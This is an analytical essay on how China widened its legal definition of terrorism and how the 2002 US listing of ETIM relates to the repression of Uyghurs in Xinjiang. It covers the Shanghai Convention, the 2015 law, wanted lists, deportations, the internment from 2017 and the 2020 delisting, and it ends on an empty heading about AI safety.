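Washington's refusal to return the detainees to China was their most important protection, and it kept all 22 out of Chinese prisons. It rested on American policy and legal obligations, not on any known promise from Beijing. It also worked from the start, while every other safeguard took years. Amnesty exposed the September 2002 interrogations about 20 months later, and the inspector general confirmed them four years after that. Parhat spent six and a half years in custody before an independent court tested the evidence against him.

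Although the court could reject the evidence, it could not make any country admit him. Albania took in the first five men about four and a half years after most of the group were captured in Pakistan, while those who went to Bermuda and Palau waited seven to eight years.

These safeguards came from American courts and officials, human rights groups, the men's lawyers and the countries that took them in. The lawyers could challenge a tribunal's decision because the government eventually had to produce the record behind it, but they had no comparable way to learn what information the Chinese delegation had taken home or to get it back.

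## How Beijing widened the meaning of terrorism

In Huzaifa Parhat's case, American officials could not prove to a court that ETIM had ties to al-Qaeda. Chinese officials have much less to prove, because under the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 a national counterterrorism body decides which groups are terrorist. A group that objects can ask only that body to review the decision, and the result of the review is final.

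By the time the law passed, Beijing had been widening the meaning of terrorism for more than fourteen years. It had signed a treaty that grouped separatism with terrorism, named exile associations as terrorist groups, chosen which bombings to call terrorism, and pressed other governments to send Uyghurs back.

### The treaty and the law

China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan wrote the "three evils" into a treaty on 15 June 2001, three months before al-Qaeda's attacks. They signed it on the day they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. *The Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism* defines terrorism fairly conventionally. The act must be intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or to cause major damage to a facility, in order to intimidate the population, violate public security or compel a government to act. An offence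 under any of ten international treaties, such as those on hijacking or hostage-taking, also counts.

The convention's definition of extremism also requires violence, such as an attempt to seize power by force. Its definition of separatism is less clear. It covers any act intended to violate a state's territorial integrity or to break up the state "in a violent manner". The English text can be read as requiring violence only for breaking up the state, so a peaceful campaign for independence could count as separatism. Only the Chinese and Russian versions are authoritative, so the English grammar cannot settle the question.

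It hardly matters inside China, because the convention leaves each member free to apply the three terms more broadly in its own laws. Members must treat all three as extraditable offences and ensure that nobody escapes punishment for them on purely political or religious grounds. A review by the OSCE (2020), a European security organisation, has a section on the convention's "absence of human rights reference, principles or benchmarks". The preamble does mention human rights, but as something that terrorists, separatists and extremists threaten.

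In December 2001, three months after 9/11, Chinese legislators revised six articles of the Criminal Law and added another, expanding the definition of "acts of terror" and increasing the penalties, according to *China's New Counter-Terrorism Law and Its Human Rights Implications*, a briefing by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group. In October 2011 legislators passed a short decision that defined terrorism, terrorist organisations and terrorists. The Diplomat's *How China Defines Terrorism* (2015) explains that an attack in Tiananmen Square in October 2013, and the violence that followed, persuaded the authorities that they needed a full statute. Work on it began in April 2014, according to a government paper reproduced by The World and Japan Database (2024).

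The first draft of China's Counterterrorism Law defined terrorism to include "thought, speech or behavior" that was subversive or sought to "influence national policy making", as Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Revise draft anti-terrorism law to protect freedom of expression, association and dissent* pointed out. This was very broad, since almost any political activity aims to influence policy. Legislators published the draft for comment, revised it, and passed the final version on 27 December 2015 with 158 votes in favour and one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*.

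The revision removed the worst of this wording. The standing committee of the National People's Congress (2015) adopted a law that, in English translation, defines terrorism as "propositions and actions" that create social panic, endanger public safety, violate people or property, or coerce state bodies. These must involve "methods such as violence, destruction, intimidation" and have political, ideological or other ends. Requiring coercive methods does limit the definition, but "such as" leaves the list of methods open, and a "proposition" can still count as terrorism.

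The law then lists "terrorist activities", including unlawfully possessing items that advocate terrorism and forcing others to publicly wear clothes or symbols that advocate it. The list ends with "other terrorist activities".

The American definition is narrower. *Executive Order 13224* (Bush, 2001) defines terrorism as an activity that meets two conditions. It must involve a violent act, or one dangerous to life, property or infrastructure. It must also appear intended to intimidate civilians, to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by means such as assassination and kidnapping.

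| Conduct | Executive Order 13224 | Shanghai Convention | 2015 Counterterrorism Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a bus to frighten the public | Terrorism | Terrorism | Terrorism |
| Sending money to a listed group | Not terrorism in itself, but grounds for freezing assets | Covered if it aids a terrorist act | Terrorist activity |
| Unlawfully owning a video that advocates terrorism | Not terrorism | Not covered | Terrorist activity |
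| Campaigning peacefully for independence | Not terrorism | Possibly separatism | Unclear, since "propositions" can count |

Part of the American order is also broad. Officials can freeze, without warning, the assets of anyone who supports a listed person or is "otherwise associated" with one. A Uyghur who had never touched a weapon could therefore lose access to his money under American rules too. But American officials still have to connect him to somebody who has committed a violent or dangerous act or poses a significant risk of doing so, whereas Chinese police can treat the video itself as the terrorist activity.

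The Chinese law also gives the police powers against "extremism", which requires no terrorist act. Police must stop people from advocating it. Schools, employers and families must help "educate" people who took part in extremist activities too minor to be crimes. A court can send a prisoner convicted of an extremist crime to an "educational placement" after he has served his full sentence, if it considers him still dangerous. Internet companies must monitor what their users send, delete terrorist or extremist content and report it to the authorities.

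Twelve UN human rights experts and working groups objected to these provisions in the UN Special Rapporteurs' *OL CHN 18/2019* (2019), a letter to the Chinese government. They complained that the law did not define extremism, and they looked for its meaning in a list of 75 signs of religious extremism that the Xinjiang authorities had issued in 2014. These signs included beards on young and middle-aged men, face veils, and clothes or goods bearing a star and crescent. The experts recommended a test, based on a 2004 Security Council resolution, that wearing a beard would not meet. An act would count as terrorism only if it was intended to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, aimed to spread terror or compel a government, and was an offence under the international terrorism conventions.

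Officials also applied the language of terrorism to Tibetans. After a riot in Lhasa in March 2008, they called the Tibetan Youth Congress "terrorist", as Kan records. *China's first counter-terror law and its implications for Tibet*, by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, reports that the state later described the Dalai Lama's religious teachings in India in July 2014 as an incitement to "extremist action".

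### The wanted lists

When the Ministry of Public Security published its first terrorist list on 15 December 2003, Zhao Yongchen, a deputy head of its counterterrorism department, said the list was based on UN resolutions as well as Chinese law. The UN had listed only one of the four organisations on it, ETIM. Zhao nevertheless asked every government to outlaw all four, freeze their assets, and arrest and hand over eleven named people. China Daily's *Terror list with links to al-Qaeda unveiled* (2003) quotes the request and sets out the accusations.

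The ministry claimed that all four organisations had carried out bombings, assassinations, arson and poisonings, but its profiles of the eleven suspects support this much better in some cases than in others. It accused one member of the East Turkistan Liberation Organization of sending people into China to make more than 40 incendiary devices, which they used in 15 attacks on shops and markets in Urumqi on 23 May 1998. It also blamed the organisation for murdering a Chinese diplomat in Kyrgyzstan in 2002. These acts would be terrorism by any definition, though nobody outside the ministry could easily verify the charges.

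In its charges against the World Uyghur Youth Congress, the ministry said that the group's president, Dolqun Isa, had taken part in "all sorts of terrorist activities", but gave no date, place or victim. It also called him a key member of the Liberation Organization. The ministry alleged that the head of the East Turkistan Information Center, which ran a well-known news website on Uyghur affairs, had planned in 1999 to bomb Chinese embassies in Africa, but it mentioned no bombing. Radio Free Asia's *Bingtuan Supreme Court Affirms Jail Terms for Uyghur Youths* (2003) reports that the ministry accused the centre of secretly sending instructions for violent attacks to a network inside China.

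If that were true, the centre would belong on a terrorist list. But the ministry published no such instructions, and other evidence suggests that it named the two groups for their political work. Amnesty International's *International community must oppose attempt to brand peaceful political activists as "terrorists"* (2003) described both as political organisations in Germany that publicised abuses in Xinjiang and advocated self-determination or independence. Amnesty accepted that some Uyghurs might have committed violent crimes, and asked governments to scrutinise each extradition request.

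Dawn's *'Terrorist' list issued by China flayed* (2003) quotes Dilxat Raxit, who represented both organisations, as telling Agence France-Presse that "terrorism and requesting political freedom are two different matters". Isa told VOA that the Chinese government regarded all Uyghurs as terrorists. That was an exaggeration, since Zhao had said the police would pursue only core members and people involved in serious violence, but Isa's own presence on the list makes Zhao's assurance hard to accept.

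The ministry's account of ETIM is awkward for Washington. According to the China Daily report, the group had killed six people in total, in two incidents in 1999. A year before the report, the US Treasury had linked ETIM to 162 deaths.

The list had little visible effect on Western governments, and Washington added none of the other three groups to its own lists. About a month later, the ministry claimed an "active response" from abroad, according to *China vows to step up intl anti terror cooperation* in People's Daily. One example was information from Pakistan about ETIM's leader, Hasan Mahsum, who had died by then.

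On 21 October 2008 the ministry issued a second list, of eight Uyghurs whom it accused of plotting attacks on that summer's Olympics as members of ETIM. It did not add another exile association. Three days later a video in TIP's name disputed the identification of the suspects, but its makers were plainly not peaceful dissidents, since they defended "jihad" against the "Chinese Communist invaders".

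### The violence of 2008

China had a violent summer before and during the Beijing Olympics. Readers can use Kan's survey to compare the violence with what officials called it. The deaths below exclude attackers.

| Date in 2008 | Place | What happened | Deaths | Official description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Shanghai | A bus exploded | 3 | Apparently not terrorism |
| 17 May | Wenzhou | A gambler drove a tractor carrying explosives at a gambling site | 17 | Not terrorism |
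| 1 July | Shanghai | A man attacked a police station | 6 | Not terrorism |
| 21 July | Kunming | Bombs exploded on two buses | 2 | "Sabotage" |
| 4 August | Kashgar | Two men attacked border guards with a truck and bombs | 16 | "Suspected terrorism" |
| 10 August | Kucha | Fifteen people threw bombs at police, government offices and businesses | 2 | "Terrorists" and "suicide bombers" |
| 12 August | Near Kashgar | Attackers stabbed guards at a checkpoint | 3 | The work of "East Turkistan" forces |
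| 21 August | Guangzhou | A man planted a bomb on a bus | None reported | Not terrorism |

The first Shanghai entry is uncertain because Kan's sentence about it is ambiguous, but the overall pattern is clear. Officials used the language of terrorism for the three attacks in Xinjiang and avoided it elsewhere. Kan concludes that they tended to apply it to Uyghurs and Tibetans but not to Han Chinese.

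Some of the difference is justified. Terrorism normally requires a political aim. The Wenzhou gambler was reportedly angry about losing money, and the man who killed six policemen in Shanghai reportedly wanted revenge for a harsh interrogation. But police said the Kashgar attackers were waging a "holy war", and the US National Counterterrorism Center also counted the attack among the year's deadliest terrorist attacks worldwide.

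But officials labelled the attacks before they knew the motives. On the day of the Kashgar attack, state media suspected terrorism and raised a possible connection with "East Turkistan". The head of Xinjiang's public security department then admitted that police had no proof that an organisation such as ETIM was responsible. On 13 August the Foreign Ministry blamed "East Turkistan" forces for the recent attacks while noting that the investigations were still under way. Officials also described two attackers who died in Kucha as suicide bombers, although nobody had established that they meant to blow themselves up.

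The bombs in Kunming killed passengers on city buses, whereas the three August attacks in Xinjiang were mainly against security forces. If the test for terrorism were indiscriminate violence against civilians, the Kunming bombings would have fit the term better.

The official language also varied with the audience. On 9 July, state media reported in English that Xinjiang police had killed and arrested members of a "holy war" training group. The original Chinese article, published in Urumqi, called them criminals and mentioned no terrorist connection. Officials did not consistently keep the word "terrorist" from the Chinese public, however. The next day, Urumqi's police announced that they had broken up five "terrorist groups" and detained 82 people in six months.

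Outsiders had trouble checking such claims. In January 2008 police raided a home in Urumqi, killed two people and captured 15 others they called terrorists. They found axes, books and knives, which are common traditional items among Uyghurs. Some residents of the building told a reporter who visited in April that they remembered nothing especially dangerous.

Yet Beijing did not exaggerate every threat. On 26 June a masked man calling himself Seyfullah threatened the Olympics in a video issued in TIP's name. The threat matched what Chinese officials had long accused Uyghur militants of planning, but state media barely mentioned it. In a second video, on 25 July, he claimed responsibility for four attacks, including the Kunming bus bombings. The authorities promptly denied the claim.

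They may have been telling the truth. Seyfullah's claims included an explosion in Guangzhou on 17 July, but the only one Kan could trace there happened in March, when cargo blew up as migrant workers unloaded it. Beijing also had reason to reassure visitors before the Games, much as it had reassured investors in the late 1990s. In October, after the visitors had left, the ministry published its list of Olympic plotters. The timing suggests that officials judged each threat partly by how much publicity would harm them, and did not always want to call an incident terrorism, even when a militant claimed responsibility.

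### Sending Uyghurs back

Chinese police could arrest Uyghurs at home without calling them terrorists, but Beijing depended on other governments to act against those abroad, and the label gave those governments a reason to cooperate. Kan's report cites critics who said that Uyghurs had been returned to China from Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Nepal and Pakistan. The international legal principle of non-refoulement forbids governments to return people to a country where they face persecution or torture.

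Shaheer Ali's case shows what the principle is meant to prevent. The UN refugee agency had recognised him as a refugee in Nepal, and he was awaiting resettlement in a third country when Nepal forced him back to China in 2002. In October 2003, Chinese state media reported his execution. A court had convicted him of "separatism" and of leading a terrorist organisation, after what Amnesty International called an apparently unfair trial. Amnesty identified the group he was accused of leading with ETIM, but that December the police named Mahsum as ETIM's head.

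The Shanghai Convention cannot explain his return. Nepal was not a member, and the treaty came into force only on 29 March 2003, according to UNODC's database entry *The Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism*. The convention also did not require Central Asian governments to grant every Chinese request. A member can refuse a request that would breach its international obligations, which for a party to the UN torture convention include not sending people back to be tortured. Members may use information they receive only for the purpose they requested it for, unless the sender agrees otherwise. These safeguards work only if governments are willing to invoke them against a powerful neighbour.

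In spring 2009, Pakistan reportedly extradited to China nine alleged militants from Xinjiang whom it had arrested in its tribal areas. The accusation was at least plausible because the Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP) operated in those areas, but the men were still at risk of torture.

The United States responded much more strongly when Cambodia returned 20 Uyghurs on 19 December 2009. They had fled Xinjiang after unrest that July. The State Department called them asylum seekers and opposed their return at the highest levels. In March 2010, Washington told Cambodia that it was suspending a shipment of 200 surplus military trucks and trailers. The penalty might deter other governments, but it came after the 20 had been returned and after Burma had reportedly deported another 17 Uyghurs and one Han in January.

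The returns continued long after the first campaign against al-Qaeda. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years. The next month, Washington announced visa restrictions on Thai officials involved in the deportation.

Beijing also used international organisations against exiles it could not bring back. One tool was the Red Notice, Interpol's request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2018* says that as recently as 2017 China used these notices against nonviolent Uyghur activists and political dissidents whom it accused of involvement in terrorism. A notice can make it risky for them to cross a border even if no country extradites them.

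The ministry's 2003 accusation against Isa was still affecting him in April 2017, when UN security officers removed him from UN headquarters in New York, where he was attending a forum on indigenous peoples. The following year Chinese diplomats tried to strip a German human rights group of its UN accreditation because it had helped him attend UN meetings. They argued that he was a terrorist, although the Security Council had never listed him.

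The authorities also put pressure on exiles through their relatives in Xinjiang. Rebiya Kadeer, a businesswoman who had spent about six years in Chinese detention, moved to the United States and in 2006 became president of the World Uyghur Congress. China linked her to terrorism. While American congressional staff were visiting Urumqi that year, the authorities beat and detained her sons.

### Beijing's defence

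Beijing's best argument is that Uyghur militants attacked civilians, and did so more often after 2012. In October 2013 a car ploughed into people in Tiananmen Square, leaving five dead and 40 injured, and TIP reportedly claimed responsibility. A mass killing at Kunming's railway station followed in March 2014, and a bombing at Urumqi's station soon afterwards. None of the victims were soldiers or police on operations, so calling the attacks armed resistance does not justify them. Any government would have tightened its laws, and Chinese legislators drafted theirs during the months of these attacks.

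Some foreign governments also regarded TIP as dangerous for their own reasons. In July 2010 Norway arrested three men with reported links to TIP and al-Qaeda. Britain banned TIP in July 2016. According to The Diplomat's *Brits Blacklist East Turkestan Islamic Movement*, the Home Office said the group wanted an independent caliphate, was based in Pakistan's tribal areas and operated in China, Central and South Asia, and Syria. The Home Office also said TIP had claimed an attack in China as recently as April 2014 but had lately been active mainly in Syria.

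The Chinese Foreign Ministry welcomed the ban as a recognition of ETIM's "terrorist nature". It had reason to, since the Home Office treated ETIM as another name for TIP and accepted that the group was active in China. But Britain's reasons for banning an armed organisation are not evidence against a news website in Germany or a trader's unregistered aid fund.

Beijing has often accused Washington of "double standards" over the Uyghurs, with some justification. Western governments do not usually wait for foreign investigators to verify an attack on their own citizens before calling it terrorism, and in 2002 American officials had accepted Chinese casualty figures uncritically. Outsiders were more sceptical of later attacks partly because Beijing made them hard to investigate. After the 2008 attacks, security forces beat two Japanese journalists in Kashgar, and police in Kucha detained other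 journalists and deleted their photographs. A decade later, the US State Department wrote that China was still obstructing attempts to verify Chinese media accounts of attacks, which were often the only ones available.

The Chinese government has also defended its laws. In *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), the State Council Information Office described terrorism and religious extremism as grave abuses of human rights, and the state's response as lawful protection against them. In *China's Legal Framework and Measures for Counterterrorism* (2024), it argued that China's definitions were "concrete and precise" and agreed with international conventions and other countries' practice. It also said that courts punished only acts that did grave harm to society, while the police dealt with minor cases through administrative penalties. The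 2015 law itself requires officials to respect human rights and religious freedom, and prohibits discrimination by ethnicity or religion.

The comparison with other countries is partly fair, since Britain also has offences of encouraging terrorism and spreading terrorist publications. But the office's own examples undermine its claim to precision. In one, a person surnamed Wan posted a video with "scenes of bloodshed and violence" on social media, and many people forwarded it. Police in Sichuan decided that the video contained elements advocating terrorism and that Wan had broken the law.

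The government chose this case to show that officials apply the definition accurately, yet its account does not identify any terrorist group, cause or threat in the video. A reader cannot tell from the published facts whether Wan shared an Islamic State execution film, which many governments would want to remove, or footage of a police beating.

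## Whether the listing caused the repression

From 2017 the Chinese authorities detained people in Xinjiang on a much larger scale than in the 1990s and defended the detentions as counterterrorism. Many Uyghurs and some scholars see a connection with Washington's decision in August 2002 to list ETIM as a terrorist organization. The listing was a cause of the repression if Beijing would have treated Uyghurs less harshly without it, but it only made the repression easier to defend abroad if Beijing would have done much the same anyway.

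### Three explanations

The argument that Washington gave Beijing a licence to repress Uyghurs comes mainly from Sean Roberts, who teaches anthropology at George Washington University. According to an article that UNPO reposted, his *Imaginary Terrorism?* (2013) concluded that Beijing had tried to tie Uyghur politics to global jihad and succeeded with American and UN help. In Axios' *The U.S. war on terror made life worse for China's Uighurs* (2020), he says ETIM "did not have the resources or the capacity to do anything inside China". Uyghur organisations go further. Campaign for Uyghurs' *CFU Welcomes Revocation of the ETIM Designation* (2020) calls the designation a pretence for genocide and says Beijing falsely linked innocent people to ETIM because of their faith and identity.

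If the listing caused the repression, the repression should have grown after 2002, Chinese officials should have relied on the listing to defend it, and removing the listing should have made the repression harder to sustain.

Others trace the repression to a history of revolt inside China that, according to Millward, began long before 2001. On this view, Beijing represses Uyghurs to hold a border region where many people resent its rule. If so, the worst campaigns should follow unrest in Xinjiang or a change of leadership, whatever Washington does.

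Roberts is closer to this view than the word "licence" suggests. Made in China Journal's *The War on the Uyghurs* (2021), an interview about his book, describes the campaign as part of a long history of settler colonialism, which the rhetoric of the war on terror "augmented". He disagrees with the domestic explanation mostly about how much the rhetoric added.

Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020), in *Understanding China's 'Preventive Repression' in Xinjiang*, summarise their argument from the journal *International Security* that Beijing changed its strategy in 2017 partly because it had come to fear contact between Uyghurs and foreign militant groups in the Middle East and South-East Asia. They say Chinese leaders considered this danger largely theoretical until about 2014, saw it become real over the next two years, and decided that the whole Muslim population was vulnerable to it. That would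 explain why the authorities chose mass re-education over arresting suspects, and why they put so much pressure on Uyghurs abroad. The scholars offer this explanation as an addition to the domestic causes.

### The campaigns before 2014

The listing cannot have started the repression, because Beijing had already issued Document No. 7 in 1996, crushed the Gulja protest in 1997 and begun a new Strike Hard campaign five months before the September 11 attacks.

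The listing did not start the terrorist accusations either. LSE's *Book Review* (2021), on Roberts's book, recounts that five weeks after 9/11 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the East Turkistan National Congress, a peaceful exile federation in Munich, a "terrorist force with the objective of splitting China". Chinese officials at the UN soon claimed that Uyghurs were directly connected to bin Laden. China offered no evidence for either accusation, and Washington did not endorse any such claim for another ten months.

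If the listing gave Beijing licence for repression, the effect should be clearest in the years just after it. Beijing did use the listing then, notably in its 2003 wanted list, which cited UN resolutions. But the large changes in Xinjiang came after 2009, 2014 and 2017, which were seven, twelve and fifteen years after the listing. A cause can take a long time to have an effect, but a longer gap leaves more room for other causes.

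Beijing evidently did not need a foreign listing to blame an exile organisation for the violence of July 2009. On 5 July, Uyghurs demonstrated in Urumqi over the killing of Uyghur workers at a toy factory in Guangdong, in southern China. The protest became a riot in which, by the official count, 197 people died, most of them Han. The UN's human rights chief called for an investigation into the causes. Beijing blamed Rebiya Kadeer and the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation that neither Washington nor the UN had ever listed.

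Beijing launched another Strike Hard campaign in May 2014, after the attacks in Tiananmen Square, Kunming and Urumqi. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), quotes the government's figures for the following five years. They include 12,995 "terrorists" arrested and more than twice as many people, 30,645, punished for illegal religious activities.

Roberts's explanation for the long gap, as he told Axios, is that years of repression after the designation helped to produce the militants whom Beijing claimed to be fighting, making the later attacks something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, reports that he counts only violence against civilians as terrorism and finds very few cases among the incidents that Beijing attributed to Uyghurs. He points out that the three worst attacks came about ten years after the listing.

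Repression plausibly produced some of the violence. The claim that the listing produced the repression is weaker, because the executions and mass trials of the 1990s had already given Uyghurs cause for resentment. The attacks of 2013 and 2014 came more than a decade after the 2002 listing, so they could not have justified it, but the gap also makes the listing a distant cause of those attacks.

### What Xi Jinping told officials

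Beijing's public statements are poor evidence of its motives, because it writes them partly for foreigners. In November 2019 the New York Times published extracts from 403 pages of internal Chinese documents, known as the Xinjiang Papers. They include speeches that Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave privately to officials during and after a visit to Xinjiang in April 2014. He called for a struggle against "terrorism, infiltration and separatism" and said officials should show "absolutely no mercy".

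According to the newspaper, Xi urged the party to copy aspects of the American war on terror after 9/11. He worried that militants might move into Central Asia after the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that Uyghurs who had trained for combat in Syria and Afghanistan could attack Xinjiang at any time. Other officials argued that Britain had suffered attacks because it put human rights above security. Xi did not order mass detention in these speeches.

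The speeches are the best evidence for Greitens and her colleagues' argument, because Xi was not addressing a foreign audience. He was, however, trying to motivate his subordinates, and a leader can sincerely believe in an exaggerated threat. The speeches also show that American policy mattered to him, though in a different way from the one Roberts emphasises. American conduct after 9/11 gave him an example, and the American withdrawal from Afghanistan made him afraid. Both influences would have existed even if the United States had never listed ETIM.

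### Mass internment from 2017

Chen Quanguo, the party secretary in Tibet, took the same post in Xinjiang in August 2016. In April 2017 the authorities began sending large numbers of people to what they called vocational education and training centres.

OHCHR interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region: 23 Uyghurs, 16 Kazakhs and one Kyrgyz. Twenty-six said they had been in facilities there since 2016, as detainees or as staff. None of those sent to a centre could leave at will or see a lawyer. Most stays lasted between two and 18 months, and nobody knew at the start how long theirs would be. Some said that, months into their detention, they had to choose an offence from a list of more than 70. South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount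 to torture or other ill-treatment.

Beijing said the centres were "schools by nature" and that people could join or quit at any time. But its policy paper of August 2019 described them as residential and said that courts or the police decided who went. The region's rules did not explicitly authorise the centres until October 2018, about 18 months after the large-scale referrals began.

The forty people OHCHR heard from, most of whom had left the country, cannot represent everyone the police detained. But OHCHR compared their accounts with laws, court decisions, official statistics, satellite images and leaked documents, and did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

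The total number of detainees remains unknown. In 2018 a UN committee quoted estimates ranging from tens of thousands to over a million. Newlines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang* puts the number at over one million since 2016, while Panda's *Sheena Greitens on Understanding China's Policies in Xinjiang* (2020) puts it at one to three million. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, used documents on the residents of particular counties and townships to estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of minority adults there were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. Leaked police spreadsheets for one county, Konasheher, give a similar figure of just over 12 per cent. The spreadsheets cover about 286,000 people, almost the county's whole population, but its rate cannot be assumed to hold across a region of more than 25 million people.

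OHCHR said it could not confirm the total number of people detained, but it concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and affected a "substantial proportion" of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. When the UN committee asked Beijing for statistics, Beijing replied that it could not give a number because people were "continuously coming and going".

The court figures are firmer, because they come from Xinjiang's own prosecutors.

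| People sentenced by courts in Xinjiang | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 30,595 | 99,326 |
| More than five years, life or death | 8,136 | 86,655 |
| Share of all sentences | 27% | 87% |

OHCHR puts the share of long sentences before 2017 at about 11 per cent, well below the share implied by its own 2016 figures, perhaps because it averaged several years. The increase is very large with either figure. The statistics do not separate terrorism from other crimes or Uyghurs from Han, so they cannot show how many of these prisoners Beijing regarded as terrorists.

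China sent a 131-page reply to the assessment. Beijing said the findings ignored its human rights achievements and the "devastating damage caused by terrorism and extremism", according to ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*. It calls its approach preventive because it claims to find people at risk and educate them before they attack anyone. It says there have been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang since 2016 and takes this as proof of success. The absence of attacks is consistent with that claim, but the large-scale internment began only after the attacks had stopped. The reply would also be more convincing if Beijing had answered OHCHR's March 2021 request for official data.

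The reasons for detention help to separate the explanations. A spreadsheet known as the Karakax list, which OHCHR considers very likely to be a genuine government document, covers 311 people from one district whom officials sent to the centres. Some were detained for applying for a passport and then not travelling. Former detainees from elsewhere said officials had held it against them that they had foreign connections or had downloaded WhatsApp. These reasons fit a government that feared contact with militants abroad.

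Other people were on the list because they had too many children, wore a veil or a beard, or were born in certain years. A veil might alarm an official looking for extremism, but having a third child is not evidence of contact with Syria. South China Morning Post also cites OHCHR figures showing that the region's birth rate fell by 48.7 per cent between 2017 and 2019, while sterilisations rose unusually sharply. This looks much more like an attempt to control and assimilate a population than counterterrorism, as the domestic explanation would predict. The authorities also detained Kazakhs, although ETIM was a Uyghur group. OHCHR does not list ETIM membership among the reasons it cites.

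### The militants in Syria

Roberts called the terrorism of the early years imaginary. Militants did exist later, though most were far from Xinjiang. After 2009, the Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP) kept a presence on the Afghan–Pakistani border and fielded a larger force in Syria during the civil war. In August 2016, a suicide bomber drove into the gates of the Chinese embassy in Bishkek, and Kyrgyz investigators blamed Uyghur militants with connections in Syria. The bombing came eight months before the mass internment began, so its timing fits the argument of Greitens and her colleagues.

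In December 2024 TIP fighters took part in the offensive that overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and the new government gave one of their commanders a senior military rank. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Washington had approved a Syrian plan to bring about 3,500 foreign fighters, mostly Uyghurs, into a new army division. A TIP official told Reuters that the group had dissolved and now answered to the Syrian defence ministry. This did not reassure Beijing, which complained about the foreign fighters in Syria and abstained that November when the Security Council's other 14 members voted to lift UN sanctions on the country's new president.

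The UN experts who monitor al-Qaeda and its affiliates still described the group in 2025 as active in Afghanistan and Syria. Their reports rely largely on information from member states and seldom identify which state made a claim, so readers, like the judges in Huzaifa Parhat's case, have trouble judging how reliable the claims are.

Even so, several kinds of evidence indicate that TIP had a substantial armed force, and any Chinese government would have worried that some TIP fighters might return to China. But they spent the war in Syria fighting Assad, and a few thousand fighters there do not explain why the police detained one adult in eight in Konasheher.

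Repression may also have helped TIP recruit. People who had fled Xinjiang had reasons to hate the Chinese government that had nothing to do with bin Laden, as Parhat told the FBI in 2002. This is the strongest part of the self-fulfilling prophecy argument, but repression could have had this effect with or without the listing.

### The partial reversal of 2020

Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, signed an order on 20 October 2020 removing ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List. The order appeared on 5 November as the U.S. State Department's *In the Matter of the Designation of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* (2020). Its operative part is one sentence and gives no reason. Dawn's *US removes shadowy group condemned by China from terror list* (2020) and DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020) reported the State Department's later explanation that for more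 than a decade there had been "no credible evidence" that the group still existed. Beijing condemned the decision.

The State Department's explanation is hard to accept as it stands. In February 2018 American forces in Afghanistan announced that they had bombed training sites belonging to the Taliban and ETIM in Badakhshan, the province that borders China. The State Department may have meant that nobody used the name ETIM any more, but the British government had treated ETIM and TIP as the same organisation since 2016. If the evidence really had been missing for a decade, Washington could have delisted ETIM years earlier, but it did so when relations with China were very bad.

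The order was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It revoked only the bar on entering the United States, the measure that mattered least to Beijing. It did not mention the asset freeze under Executive Order 13224, and ETIM stayed on the UN list.

Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* predicted that the removal would weaken Beijing's case, but there is little sign that it changed anything in Xinjiang. Beijing had announced in December 2019, almost a year before the removal, that all the "trainees" in its detention centres had graduated. OHCHR could not confirm that the centres had closed, and found that the laws behind them remained in force. Many of the people sentenced in 2017 were still in prison. Satellite images showed that one detention centre near Urumqi grew from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020.

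Foreign governments do not seem to have changed course because of the order either. Western criticism had been growing since 2018, while ETIM was still on all three lists. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on OHCHR's assessment. The American reversal made no visible difference to Thailand's policy: it sent about a hundred Uyghurs to China in 2015 and another 40 in 2025.

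The reversal is still a weak test of Roberts's argument, because the listing may have been useful to Beijing mainly at the start. By 2020 Beijing had its own counterterrorism law, a network of detention centres and 18 years of official statements about ETIM, and ending one American designation could not undo them.

### What Beijing got from the listing

The listing's clearest use was diplomatic. In 2019, when the internment was already an international scandal, the UN's counterterrorism chief visited Xinjiang, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry celebrated a "broad consensus" with the UN on counterterrorism. That July, 37 governments signed a letter praising China's counterterrorism and "deradicalization" in Xinjiang. SOAS China Institute's *The Politics of Naming Xinjiang Violence as Terrorism (I)* (2021) observes that references to ETIM as a UN-listed group continued to support the official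 defence of the emergency measures.

Many of those governments had other reasons to please Beijing, including trade and their own dislike of human rights criticism. They might well have signed even if ETIM had never been listed. But the listing let them say they were supporting action against an enemy the Security Council had recognised, and it made Beijing's claims harder for critics to dismiss. The listing probably did the most harm to Uyghurs abroad, whose safety depended on foreign officials.

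The listing is therefore better described as cover for the repression than as its cause. Beijing's policies in Xinjiang had domestic origins, and its fear of foreign militants helps explain why they became so much harsher in 2017. The American war on terror gave Xi an example to cite, which contributed more than the listing did but still comes nowhere near explaining the camps. Cover can also have some effect on policy, since a government may go further when it expects less criticism, but nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that the listing changed a decision about Xinjiang.

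## What Chinese rules mean by AI safety

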